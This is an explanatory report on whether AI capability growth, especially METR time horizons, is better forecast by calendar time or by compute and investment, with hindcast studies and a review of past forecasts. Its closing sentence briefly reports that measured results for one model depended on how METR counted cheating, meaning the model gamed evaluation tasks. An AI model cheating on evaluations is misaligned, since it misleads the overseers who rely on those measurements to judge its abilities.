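Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. They assumed that a model's horizon depends only on its effective compute. They modelled algorithmic progress with the idea-production equation from the section on researchers, but with experiment compute as the only input. They also assumed that companies split their research and development (R&D) compute between experiments and training in constant proportions.

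Under these assumptions, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at r times the growth rate of experimental computation, where r is the returns to research. Adding the growth rate of training compute gives the growth rate of effective compute, which leads to the paper's main equation:

growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth rate of R&D computation

Here s is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and r is the indirect effect of experiments that lead to better algorithms. All the growth rates are continuous, so a fall from 4× to 2× a year halves the rate. If the horizon had been doubling every 7 months, such a slowdown would lengthen its doubling time to 14 months.

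Whitfill and colleagues could make a forecast without knowing s or r. They divided the past growth rate of OpenAI's time horizons by that of its R&D computation, then multiplied the result by the expected future growth rate of computation. But both series are nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale between 2018 and 2025, with almost the same slope. By Sahal's argument, the ratio would be the same even if horizons depended only on the date.

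The researchers therefore looked for cases where computation varied but methods didn't. They chose two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. For Qwen, they estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted a single slope to the logarithms of horizon and training compute across 30 data points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

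The horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied within the family. When the researchers replaced each model's computation with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, R² rose to 0.949.

This supports a constant s over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but the evidence comes from only two families. It also can't show whether better algorithms require more experimental computation, because the methods within each family are fixed. Whitfill and colleagues used their value for s to estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 37×). If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of computation, and training compute had been growing 5× a year, halving the growth rate of computation would slow the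 growth of time horizons by 28%, compared with 50% in the paper's model.

### How much later long tasks would arrive

Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's future computation from the company's own spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that FLOP per dollar would continue to improve at its past rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's computation grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the old trend implies.

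A slowdown delays more distant milestones longer because more of the remaining progress happens after it begins. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive in 2030, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive in 2036. An agent's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon takes longer to reach a month.

The delays could be even longer if the levelling off in the two model families is real. When the researchers let s decline as compute increased, their fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

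According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, OpenAI has since raised its projected spending on computing to 2030 from about $600 billion in February 2026 to about $856 billion in July, although the later figure may include infrastructure that the earlier one left out. In *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, Muppidi and Palazzolo report another forecast, that the company will spend $665 billion on running and training its AI.

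A higher total doesn't necessarily remove the slowdown, because the model depends on growth rates. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, about $343 billion remains for the last three years. Training costs would then double in 2027 but grow only about 1.3× a year afterwards. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49× a year, training compute would grow about 3× in 2027 and just under 2× a year after that. That is still a substantial slowdown, though the July projection may have changed the figures for individual years.

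Other companies face some of the same limits. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Renting a few chips takes almost no time, but building a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also prefer to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of computing around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. It is unsure how large the effect is, and notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

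Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes another limit. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, partly because it took a larger share of the world's AI chips. If the top two companies start with 20% of the world's computing and grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×, they will have over 80% within five years. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the total. For them to keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

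Growth in training compute may slow before growth in total computation does. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Without the 1.4× yearly increase in training time, growth of 5× a year would fall to 3.6×, unless developers used more chips. But companies could sustain the old rate for a year or two by moving computation from other uses to training.

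### Problems with the assumptions

Research also needs people, so Whitfill and colleagues checked what would happen if the number of staff kept growing at its recent rate of 1.6× a year while the growth rate of computation halved. Time horizon growth would fall by about 45%, instead of 50%. Their calculation gives labour a weight of about two-thirds, whereas Ho and Whitfill had guessed that computation's weight was two-thirds. Swapping the weights makes little difference. If computation had been growing 4× a year, horizon growth would fall by 43% with the paper's weights and 47% with the weights reversed.

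The model could be much less accurate if AI systems supply the labour, because each improvement in software could then speed up the next. The paper treats computation as the only bottleneck, which rules out this kind of self-reinforcing progress. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast would apply only until such progress began.

There is some evidence that AI models already speed up research. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8×. Because the assignment was random, the model probably caused the difference. But METR counted hours of human work, and a faster model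 might also have led people to use more computation per hour, so the study doesn't show that research would speed up with a fixed amount of computation.

Newer models may help much less where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks requiring judgment from METR's November update, in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

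METR's study of Anthropic challenges the assumption more directly, because METR judged that AI's help with research probably explained most of the company's recent speedup. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic also reportedly doubled its quarterly spending on computation from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. A model based on computation alone would also predict faster progress after such an increase. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from separating the two causes, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

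The main equation also relies on constant growth in both time horizons and computation. Even before METR revised its task set, *METR Time Horizons* argued that the horizons of models released in 2024 and 2025 were doubling about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as the original trend. METR's revised data show horizons growing 6.9× a year since 2023, while OpenAI's computation grew about 4× a year. On a logarithmic scale, horizons therefore grew about 1.4 times as fast as computation, whereas the two grew at nearly the same rate in the paper's data. Part of the difference comes from METR's new tasks and from comparing the whole industry with one company. If the rest is real, neither the paper's ratio nor the yearly rate that a simple extrapolation would use has stayed constant.

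### The case for calendar time

In an informal analysis on an online forum, a commenter defended simple extrapolation by comparing AI with semiconductors, arguing that someone who had forecast chip progress from investment in 1990 would have done badly. In the commenter's charts, which Claude produced, Moore's law did not fit well against the industry's combined annual revenue and investment. Cumulative investment fitted notably better, and calendar years slightly better still. Shifting the investment data by three years made no important difference.

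The commenter suggested that some progress has to happen in sequence, however much money is available. Some influences slow the trend, such as harder problems, and others speed it up, such as better chips for designing new chips. Unless one of them becomes very large, they roughly cancel out, which leaves a straight line against time.

This is weak evidence for time as a cause. Cumulative investment grew fairly smoothly over the period, so by Sahal's argument it should fit almost as well as time does, and a slightly better fit for either means little. The commenter also ended the fit in 2010 and thought cumulative investment would probably fit better after that, but only because companies invested less once Moore's law began to fail. That would be another case of progress affecting investment.

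One respondent asked why, if a large change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change would not at least bend it. Another argued that the comparison was flawed, because chips get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, whereas time horizons depend more directly on the scale of the inputs to each model. Evidence from Llama and Qwen supports the second argument. Within each family, models trained with more compute had longer horizons, even though the developer used nearly the same methods.

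### Wartime production as a natural experiment

Lafond and colleagues studied the American arms industry during the Second World War as a case in which production changed for reasons unrelated to its cost. Orders depended mainly on the fighting. A government review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production rose quickly, levelled off and often fell again, so it didn't follow an exponential trend.

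Ford, for example, began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 vehicles a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the working hours needed per vehicle continued to fall more or less steadily. Plotted against the cumulative number of vehicles on logarithmic axes, they formed an almost straight line. Economies of scale can't explain why the hours kept falling while monthly output shrank.

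Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. They modeled the monthly change in cost using the growth of cumulative production and a constant for everything that improved with time alone. In the data on working hours, cumulative production grew 20.1% a month. Multiplying this by the estimated exponent of 0.217 gives a fall of 4.4% a month from experience. The constant contributed another 2.2%, for a total fall of 6.6% a month.

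| Data | Number of series | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall due to time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

The researchers conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally, and the version published in 2022 keeps that conclusion. If that were also true in the example at the start of this section, slowing production from doubling every year to every two years would reduce the eight-year fall in cost from 16-fold to 8-fold. The production-based law alone predicted a 4-fold fall.

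The even split is an average over products that differed greatly, and the evidence is strongest for working hours. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, although the estimates were then very imprecise. The results also depend on the researchers' estimates of how much of each product the industry had made before the war. Changing these estimates often gave time a larger role, but its share stayed below about 70% under any plausible assumption.

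"Experience" here includes anything that rose with production. An earlier study of Liberty cargo ships found that most of the apparent learning came from better equipment. Another, of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, found that productivity stopped improving when production fell, unlike at Ford. *Learning by necessity* found that wartime plants responded to surging demand by improving production methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism, mainly when they were short of capacity. A similar increase in orders might therefore have less effect in an industry with spare capacity.

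Wartime factories mostly produced large numbers of fixed designs, whereas AI developers regularly replace their models, so we can't assume the even split holds for AI. A comparable experiment in AI would require computation to change for a reason unrelated to progress, such as an earthquake at a chip factory. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections would be less informative, even if it happened on schedule. If companies cut spending because new models had disappointed them, computation and progress would slow together, whichever was the cause.

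## Which denominator predicts best: tests on past data

Denominators that fit the past equally well may predict the future differently. Researchers test them with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only data up to a past date and then scored against what followed. The largest hindcasts compare years and cumulative production as denominators across dozens of technologies. A much smaller one, for AI, compares years and training compute.

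### Scoring a hindcast

Suppose an analyst has a product's prices from 1990 to 2010. The analyst hides the prices after 1999, fits a formula to the rest and predicts the price in 2005. If the formula gives $20 and the true price was $10, the error is log(20/10), or 0.30 in base-ten logarithms. A prediction of $5 would have an error of −0.30. On this scale, predicting twice the true price is as bad as predicting half of it, and the analyst can combine errors for products as different as transistors and beer. The analyst then repeats the exercise for every other cutoff and target year.

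Hindcasts are necessary because a formula can fit old data closely and still predict badly. Suppose a product cost $100, $88, $83, $71, $67 and $58 over six years. A steady exponential decline misses most of these prices slightly and predicts about $53 for the seventh year. A polynomial with six adjustable constants matches all six prices exactly and predicts −$54, because its extra constants fit the random variation as well as the trend. Statisticians call this overfitting. If we chose the formula that best fit those six prices, we would choose the polynomial.

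### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies. For each cutoff year, they fitted every formula to the data from all earlier years and predicted the cost in each later year.

| Law | What cost depends on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
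| Moore | Date | Close behind, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Production in that year | Worst over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Production in that year and cumulative production before it | Worst over long periods |
| Nordhaus | Date and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus law from the final ranking and compared the other five on 37,745 errors. Errors grow with the length of the forecast, so they needed a rule for comparing forecasts of different lengths. They found that the square root of the error's size grows roughly in a straight line:

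√|error| = a + b × years ahead

For all five laws, the starting value a was between 0.16 and 0.19, and the yearly increase b was between 0.024 and 0.028. With mid-range values, a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 3 after twenty.

The statistical evidence for the ranking is mixed. Goddard's law had a significantly higher starting error than any other law. The errors of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen law grew significantly faster than Wright's, probably because its additional constant led to overfitting. The errors of Moore's law also grew faster than Wright's, but the difference was only borderline significant.

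How well a law predicted costs depended far more on the technology than on the law. The values of a differed by up to 0.27 between technologies, compared with 0.03 between laws, and the values of b by up to 0.033, compared with 0.004. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. An analyst predicting the cost of an unfamiliar technology would therefore learn more from its past volatility than from the debate between Moore's law and Wright's.

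Under Goddard's law, falling costs come entirely from economies of scale. Its poor short-term forecasts suggest that cumulative production contains information that yearly output lacks, as one would expect if manufacturers learn from experience. But yearly output rarely fell much in these data, so it and cumulative production seldom moved in different directions.

The failure of the Nordhaus law shows how overfitting can happen with only one extra constant. Suppose cost falls 10% a year while cumulative production grows 20% a year, both as continuous rates. In one formula that fits, cost falls 10% a year and production has no effect. In another, cost rises 30% a year but falls 2% for each 1% of production growth, which also gives a net fall of 10% a year. Random variation in a short series can easily cause a regression to produce the second formula. If production growth then slows to 15%,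 that formula predicts that cost will stop falling.

### Wright's law had extra information

Wright's law predicts the cost at a given level of production, so forecasting the cost in a given year also requires a forecast of production. The hindcasts used actual production instead, which gave Wright's law an advantage over Moore's law, which predicts cost from time alone.

This advantage can be large. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated a Wright exponent of about 0.85 for transistors. Even if Wright's law were exactly right, a twofold overestimate of cumulative transistor production would make the cost forecast too low by a factor of 1.8. Wright's narrow lead in the ranking might disappear if the test included such mistakes.

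Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts on 51 technologies, again treating future production as known. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, as Sahal's result implies when production grows steadily. Lafond and colleagues also compared how much of the yearly change in cost each law leaves unexplained. By that measure, neither law is consistently better for computer hardware.

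| Product | Unexplained variation, Moore's law | Unexplained variation, Wright's law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Laser diodes | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.314 | 0.364 |

(These are standard deviations in natural logarithms. They come from the full records, so they measure fit, although they also determine how large the forecast errors should be.)

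Lafond and colleagues cite earlier studies that reached conflicting conclusions. A 2008 study by Stephan Alberth found Wright's law vastly superior. Alberth measured how far ahead a forecast looked in doublings of production instead of years. Christopher Magee and colleagues, who used yearly patents as the measure of experience, found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially, which favours time as the denominator.

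Wright's law should predict clearly better than a time trend only where production has grown unevenly, because uneven growth makes production's effect on cost easier to measure. Wartime production grew unevenly, and Lafond and colleagues found that time and experience contributed roughly equally to its falling costs. Forecasts from Wright's law also become less precise when production growth speeds up, which is when the law would be most useful. If production grows twice as fast in the future as it did in the past, an error in the estimated exponent has twice the effect on the forecast and contributes four times as much to the expected squared error.

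The question was still open in November 2026, when Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the cost of solar power in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* Moore's law gives about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible plans for replacing fossil fuels. The forecasts differ because solar power's growth has to slow. At current rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. But Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the difference small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

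### How errors grow with time

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a different form of Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a fixed trend line, which implies that costs return to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond instead started each forecast from the latest cost and assumed that random shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage raises a product's price by 20%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. This gave better forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

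It also led to a formula for how wrong a forecast should be. Leaving out a correction for small samples, the formula is

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of the random yearly change in the logarithm of cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random changes that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from errors in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year ahead. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past record.

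To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as this simple version of the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond could explain the excess if good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. However, they chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, and a direct estimate from the individual technologies gave a much weaker effect. The final agreement between formula and data is therefore weaker evidence for the formula than it appears.

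The sample also favoured successful technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. Even among the remaining 53, progress over the longest periods tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

Fast-improving technologies were harder to predict. The cost of milk fell 2% a year, and the yearly change typically differed from the average by about 2 percentage points. The cost of a transistor fell 39% a year, with typical random changes of around a quarter. AI has improved faster than almost anything in the sample, and its records are short. If the formula applied to AI, misjudging the trend would add twice as much expected squared error as new shocks would to a six-year forecast based on three years of data.

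### Six routes to an AI benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared release date with training compute as a basis for forecasting AI progress. They used 38 language models with public scores on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

The researchers used six methods to predict benchmark scores, three based on date and three on computation. In each set, the simplest method predicted the score directly, using an S-shaped curve because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. The other two first used a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. One used a general score that summarized each model's results across benchmarks. The other used the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from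 two models and vote for the better one.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. This expanding window keeps any method from using scores that came later than its forecast. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, as a root mean square so that large misses count more. An error of 0.082 is about eight percentage points.

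| Route | From training compute | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the benchmark | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the general score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date combined with the general score gave the best predictions. The researchers used each model's actual training compute, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict. This gave training compute the same advantage that production had in the tests of Wright's law.

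The general score may help because it averages out the peculiarities of individual benchmarks. It also uses more of the data, since the researchers could fit the second step to all their models, not just the few on the frontier.

### Why computation wins one test and loses the other

In another test, Pimpale and colleagues checked how well each quantity alone predicted benchmark scores across all models, not just those on the frontier.

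| Predictor | Typical error across all models |
| --- | --- |
| General score from the other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

(The first two can't forecast unreleased models by themselves, since someone has to test a model to obtain them.)

Training computation now predicts scores much better than release date does. Developers often release large and small models at the same time, and a date can't distinguish between them. Suppose a company releases two models on the same day, a large one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that scores 70% and a small one trained with 10²³ FLOP that scores 40%. A formula based on computation can predict both scores correctly, but one based on date must predict the same score for both, so it will be wrong by at least 15 points for at least one of them.

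A test of frontier models leaves out small models. The remaining models mostly had large training budgets for their time, so a later date usually means more computation. It also means better methods, which a FLOP count misses. If a formula based on computation predicts a score of 70% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, it predicts the same score for another company's model trained with that much computation a year later, even if better methods bring the later model's score to 80%. The trend by date already includes that year of better methods.

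The numbers only partly fit this explanation. Restricting the test to frontier models shrank computation's lead from 0.044 to 0.006 but did not eliminate it. Release date did better only when the forecast went through a measure of general ability. The results for computation also vary from 0.105 with one measure to 0.197 with the other, which suggests that chance strongly influenced the ranking.

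The date and computation columns may not cover the same models, because the definition of a frontier model depends on the input. A frontier model is one that no earlier model had beaten when the input is date, and one that no model with less training compute had beaten when the input is computation, so an efficient small model can qualify under the second definition. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, which is too short to show which input works better over several years or after the growth of computation slows.

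In this small test, release date was the better basis for a regulator predicting what the best models will be able to do next year. A company predicting how well a particular model of a planned size will perform has more reason to use computation.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a later analysis of a different set of models, also found a close relation with date. It examined 96 versions of AI models, each with scores on twelve benchmarks as of July 2026. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. In a group of 58 versions with known training compute, adding compute to the analysis did not strengthen the result, which Zhu attributes to later models also being larger.

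Zhu also predicted each model's results on four benchmarks of paid or practical work. Release timing and model size together explained 46% of the variation, while a simple average of each model's other scores explained 77%. Zhu used some models' results to predict others' in the same snapshot, regardless of release order, so this was not a hindcast.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and the Chatbot Arena rating to forecast results on three tests of AI agents. They didn't use computation because developers no longer published it for most leading models. They chose the rating over the general score, which had done slightly better in the hindcasts, because more of the leading models had ratings.

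The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the effort put into the tools and instructions that help a model perform, and it can matter as much as the model itself. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing faults in real software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

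| Test | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, experts score 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

By January 2026, the best result a leading developer had reported on SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt per problem was about 81%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The high forecast was therefore about six points too optimistic. The same method typically missed by 9.5 points in the hindcasts, so this error was smaller, even though the forecast was made almost a year ahead. The low forecast of 54% was never a prediction of the best available performance, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 62% with better tools.

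One fairly accurate forecast doesn't show that release date is the best denominator. Training budgets kept growing during the year, so a forecast based on training compute might have done equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likewise extrapolates a general score by date and warns that slower growth in training compute could make its forecast wrong.

### Seven systems with both measurements

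Testing whether training compute or date better predicts performance on long agent tasks would require many models with both a known training compute and a time horizon. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for such models among a selection of 62 AI systems up to August 2026.

| Available data | Number of systems |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate of training compute only | 36 |
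| METR time horizon only | 19 |
| Both | 7 |

Estimates of training compute and METR time horizons mostly cover different systems. All 35 open-weight models in the selection had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a time horizon but only 8 had a compute estimate, and none of those 8 was released in 2026. The missing compute estimates are therefore concentrated among the newest and strongest systems, which matter most to forecasters. This gap is one reason the evidence of Whitfill and colleagues comes from only two model families.

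An expanding-window test on seven systems would have very little data. If the first forecast used four systems, only three would be left to predict. Costa's selection is not a complete list of AI models, so a wider search might find more systems, but the pattern of missing data would probably be similar.

Even the time horizons alone don't form a consistent series. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and its new task set. A doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. A test that fits a trend to horizons from the old set and scores it against horizons from the new set would therefore make progress look faster than predicted, even if the trend had continued unchanged. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a difference about half as large would take around 31 systems measured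 on both sets.

The results also depend heavily on one organization. METR's time horizon project produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. If METR's tasks exaggerate progress, the error affects all 52, and more measurements from the same project would not reveal it.

Costa accepts that a forecasting model based on release dates may be useful even when computation is unknown. Release dates are also practical to use because companies announce them for every AI model, though this availability is not evidence of what causes progress.

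### Untested denominators

None of these tests used dollars spent, researchers or joules to predict progress. Nagy and colleagues measured cost in dollars, but cost was the quantity they predicted. Farmer and Lafond expected data on patents or research and development to improve on their simple trend, but did not test this.

Testing on past data whether researcher counts predict progress would require yearly figures for both research effort and the technology it improved. Bloom and colleagues, for chips, and Ho and Whitfill, for AI software, both assume a constant rate of progress, so their estimates contain no year-to-year changes to predict. Those estimates therefore can't be used to test whether counting researchers would have produced better forecasts than extrapolating by date.

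For energy, the nearest thing to a test is the slowdown in Koomey's law after 2000. Extrapolating the old trend from that year would have overestimated the next decade's gain in computations per joule more than fivefold. This shows that calendar time predicted energy efficiency poorly. To test energy as a denominator, researchers would have to predict AI capabilities from the electricity that developers used.

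## Published forecasts and what happened to them

A forecast, unlike a hindcast, requires choosing a denominator, a growth rate and a target in advance. Several well-known forecasts about computing and AI are now old enough to check, at least in part.

### Brain-equivalent computing for $1,000

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used dollars as the denominator. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that the human brain performs 10¹³ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He based this on robot vision programs, which needed about a billion instructions per second to do what the retina does, and on the brain being about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s.

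In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020.

The table compares these forecasts with the launch prices of Nvidia graphics cards, adjusting the two later forecasts for inflation. Using only the card's price understates the cost of a whole computer.

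| Forecast | Calculations per second | Date for $1,000 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2030 | Reached by 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | Nearly reached in 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | About 300 times too little in 2020 |

Kurzweil's forecast was wrong because its target was 200 times higher than Moravec's and because it assumed that computing per dollar would double every year, or grow about eight-million-fold between 1997 and 2020. Combining Nordhaus's rate of 1.84× a year until 2006 with the later growth of 32% to 41% a year for Nvidia's data-centre chips gives a gain of roughly 20,000-fold over the same period. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, it will reach Kurzweil's level around 2037 to 2041.

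Reaching the hardware target revealed little about what AI could do. When $1,000 first bought 10¹³ calculations per second, programs could beat the best Go players but could not hold a conversation. GPT-4 came out five months after the 2022 card and had a time horizon of four minutes. The price of computing speed covers the cost of running a brain-sized program but leaves out the cost of creating it. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second about 160,000 years. Recent models got their abilities from training budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the $1,000 machines in the trend.

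Kurzweil treated software separately and expected a computer to pass for a human in conversation by 2029. That forecast has held up much better than his hardware forecast.

### Processors at 10 GHz

Intel's Pentium processor ran at up to 66 MHz in 1993, and the Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz in late 2000. Clock speed had grown by about 50% a year, which would have led to 10 GHz by 2005. In December 2000 Intel said it would be able to build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. The semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap projected slower growth, about 24% a year, but still showed clock speeds of 11.5 GHz in 2010.

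Intel's desktop processors reached 3.8 GHz in 2004 and were still below 4 GHz in 2010, about a third of what the roadmap had forecast. In 2024, the fastest briefly reached 6.2 GHz. Heat limited clock speeds once manufacturers could no longer keep lowering the supply voltage.

Anyone who looked beyond the yearly trend could have seen the problem in advance. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that, on their current course, processors would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Transistor counts, plotted against the same years, stayed close to their old trend. Both forecasts used years as the denominator, so that choice can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded.

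### Training compute that doubled every 3.4 months

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*. They found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012 (cited in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). That is growth of about 11.5× a year. They didn't predict how long the trend would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

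Others pointed out that budgets could not keep up. Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute noted the same year that the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. To sustain the trend, spending on the largest run would have to grow between 6.5× and 9.5× a year. If the largest run cost $10 million in 2018, its 2023 counterpart would cost more than $100 billion. Carey's colleague Ben Garfinkel argued that the finding could be a reason to expect slower progress. If recent achievements had depended on such rapid growth in computation, they would become harder to repeat once that growth slowed.

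The warnings were right, and the slowdown came sooner than Carey thought it had to. The largest system in OpenAI's data, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, had used roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP by October 2017. Extending the trend from there gives 10²⁶ FLOP in spring 2020. GPT-3, the leading model that spring, used 3.1 × 10²³. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to use more than 10²⁶ was Grok-3 in February 2025, almost five years later than the trend implied. Epoch AI also found evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

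Training compute has since grown about 5× a year. The faster early rate was possible because researchers began with small budgets and a few chips, and could increase both many times over before cost became a serious obstacle. A trend in dollars per year would have quickly shown how much room for such increases was left, which a trend in computation per year does not show.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

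On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for the year. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by 31 December was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The longest horizon at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's, at 4 hours 49 minutes. It would grow to about 20 hours by the end of the year at METR's estimate of the long-run trend, or to about 40 hours at the faster rate since 2023. Cotra had noticed the possible speedup but gave it little weight.

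Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 12 hours to 100 in that time requires a doubling about every 107 days, faster than even METR's recent trend.

Cotra expected the trend to bend upwards because agents that can handle tasks lasting days or weeks might complete much larger projects by dividing the work among themselves. People usually split a year-long project into parts of that length. Cotra doubted that this would fully work for agents, because planning a six-month project precisely enough to hand out the pieces might itself take two months.

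METR's tests may never show which of Cotra's two forecasts was closer, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from below both forecasts to above both, depending on how METR counted cheating.

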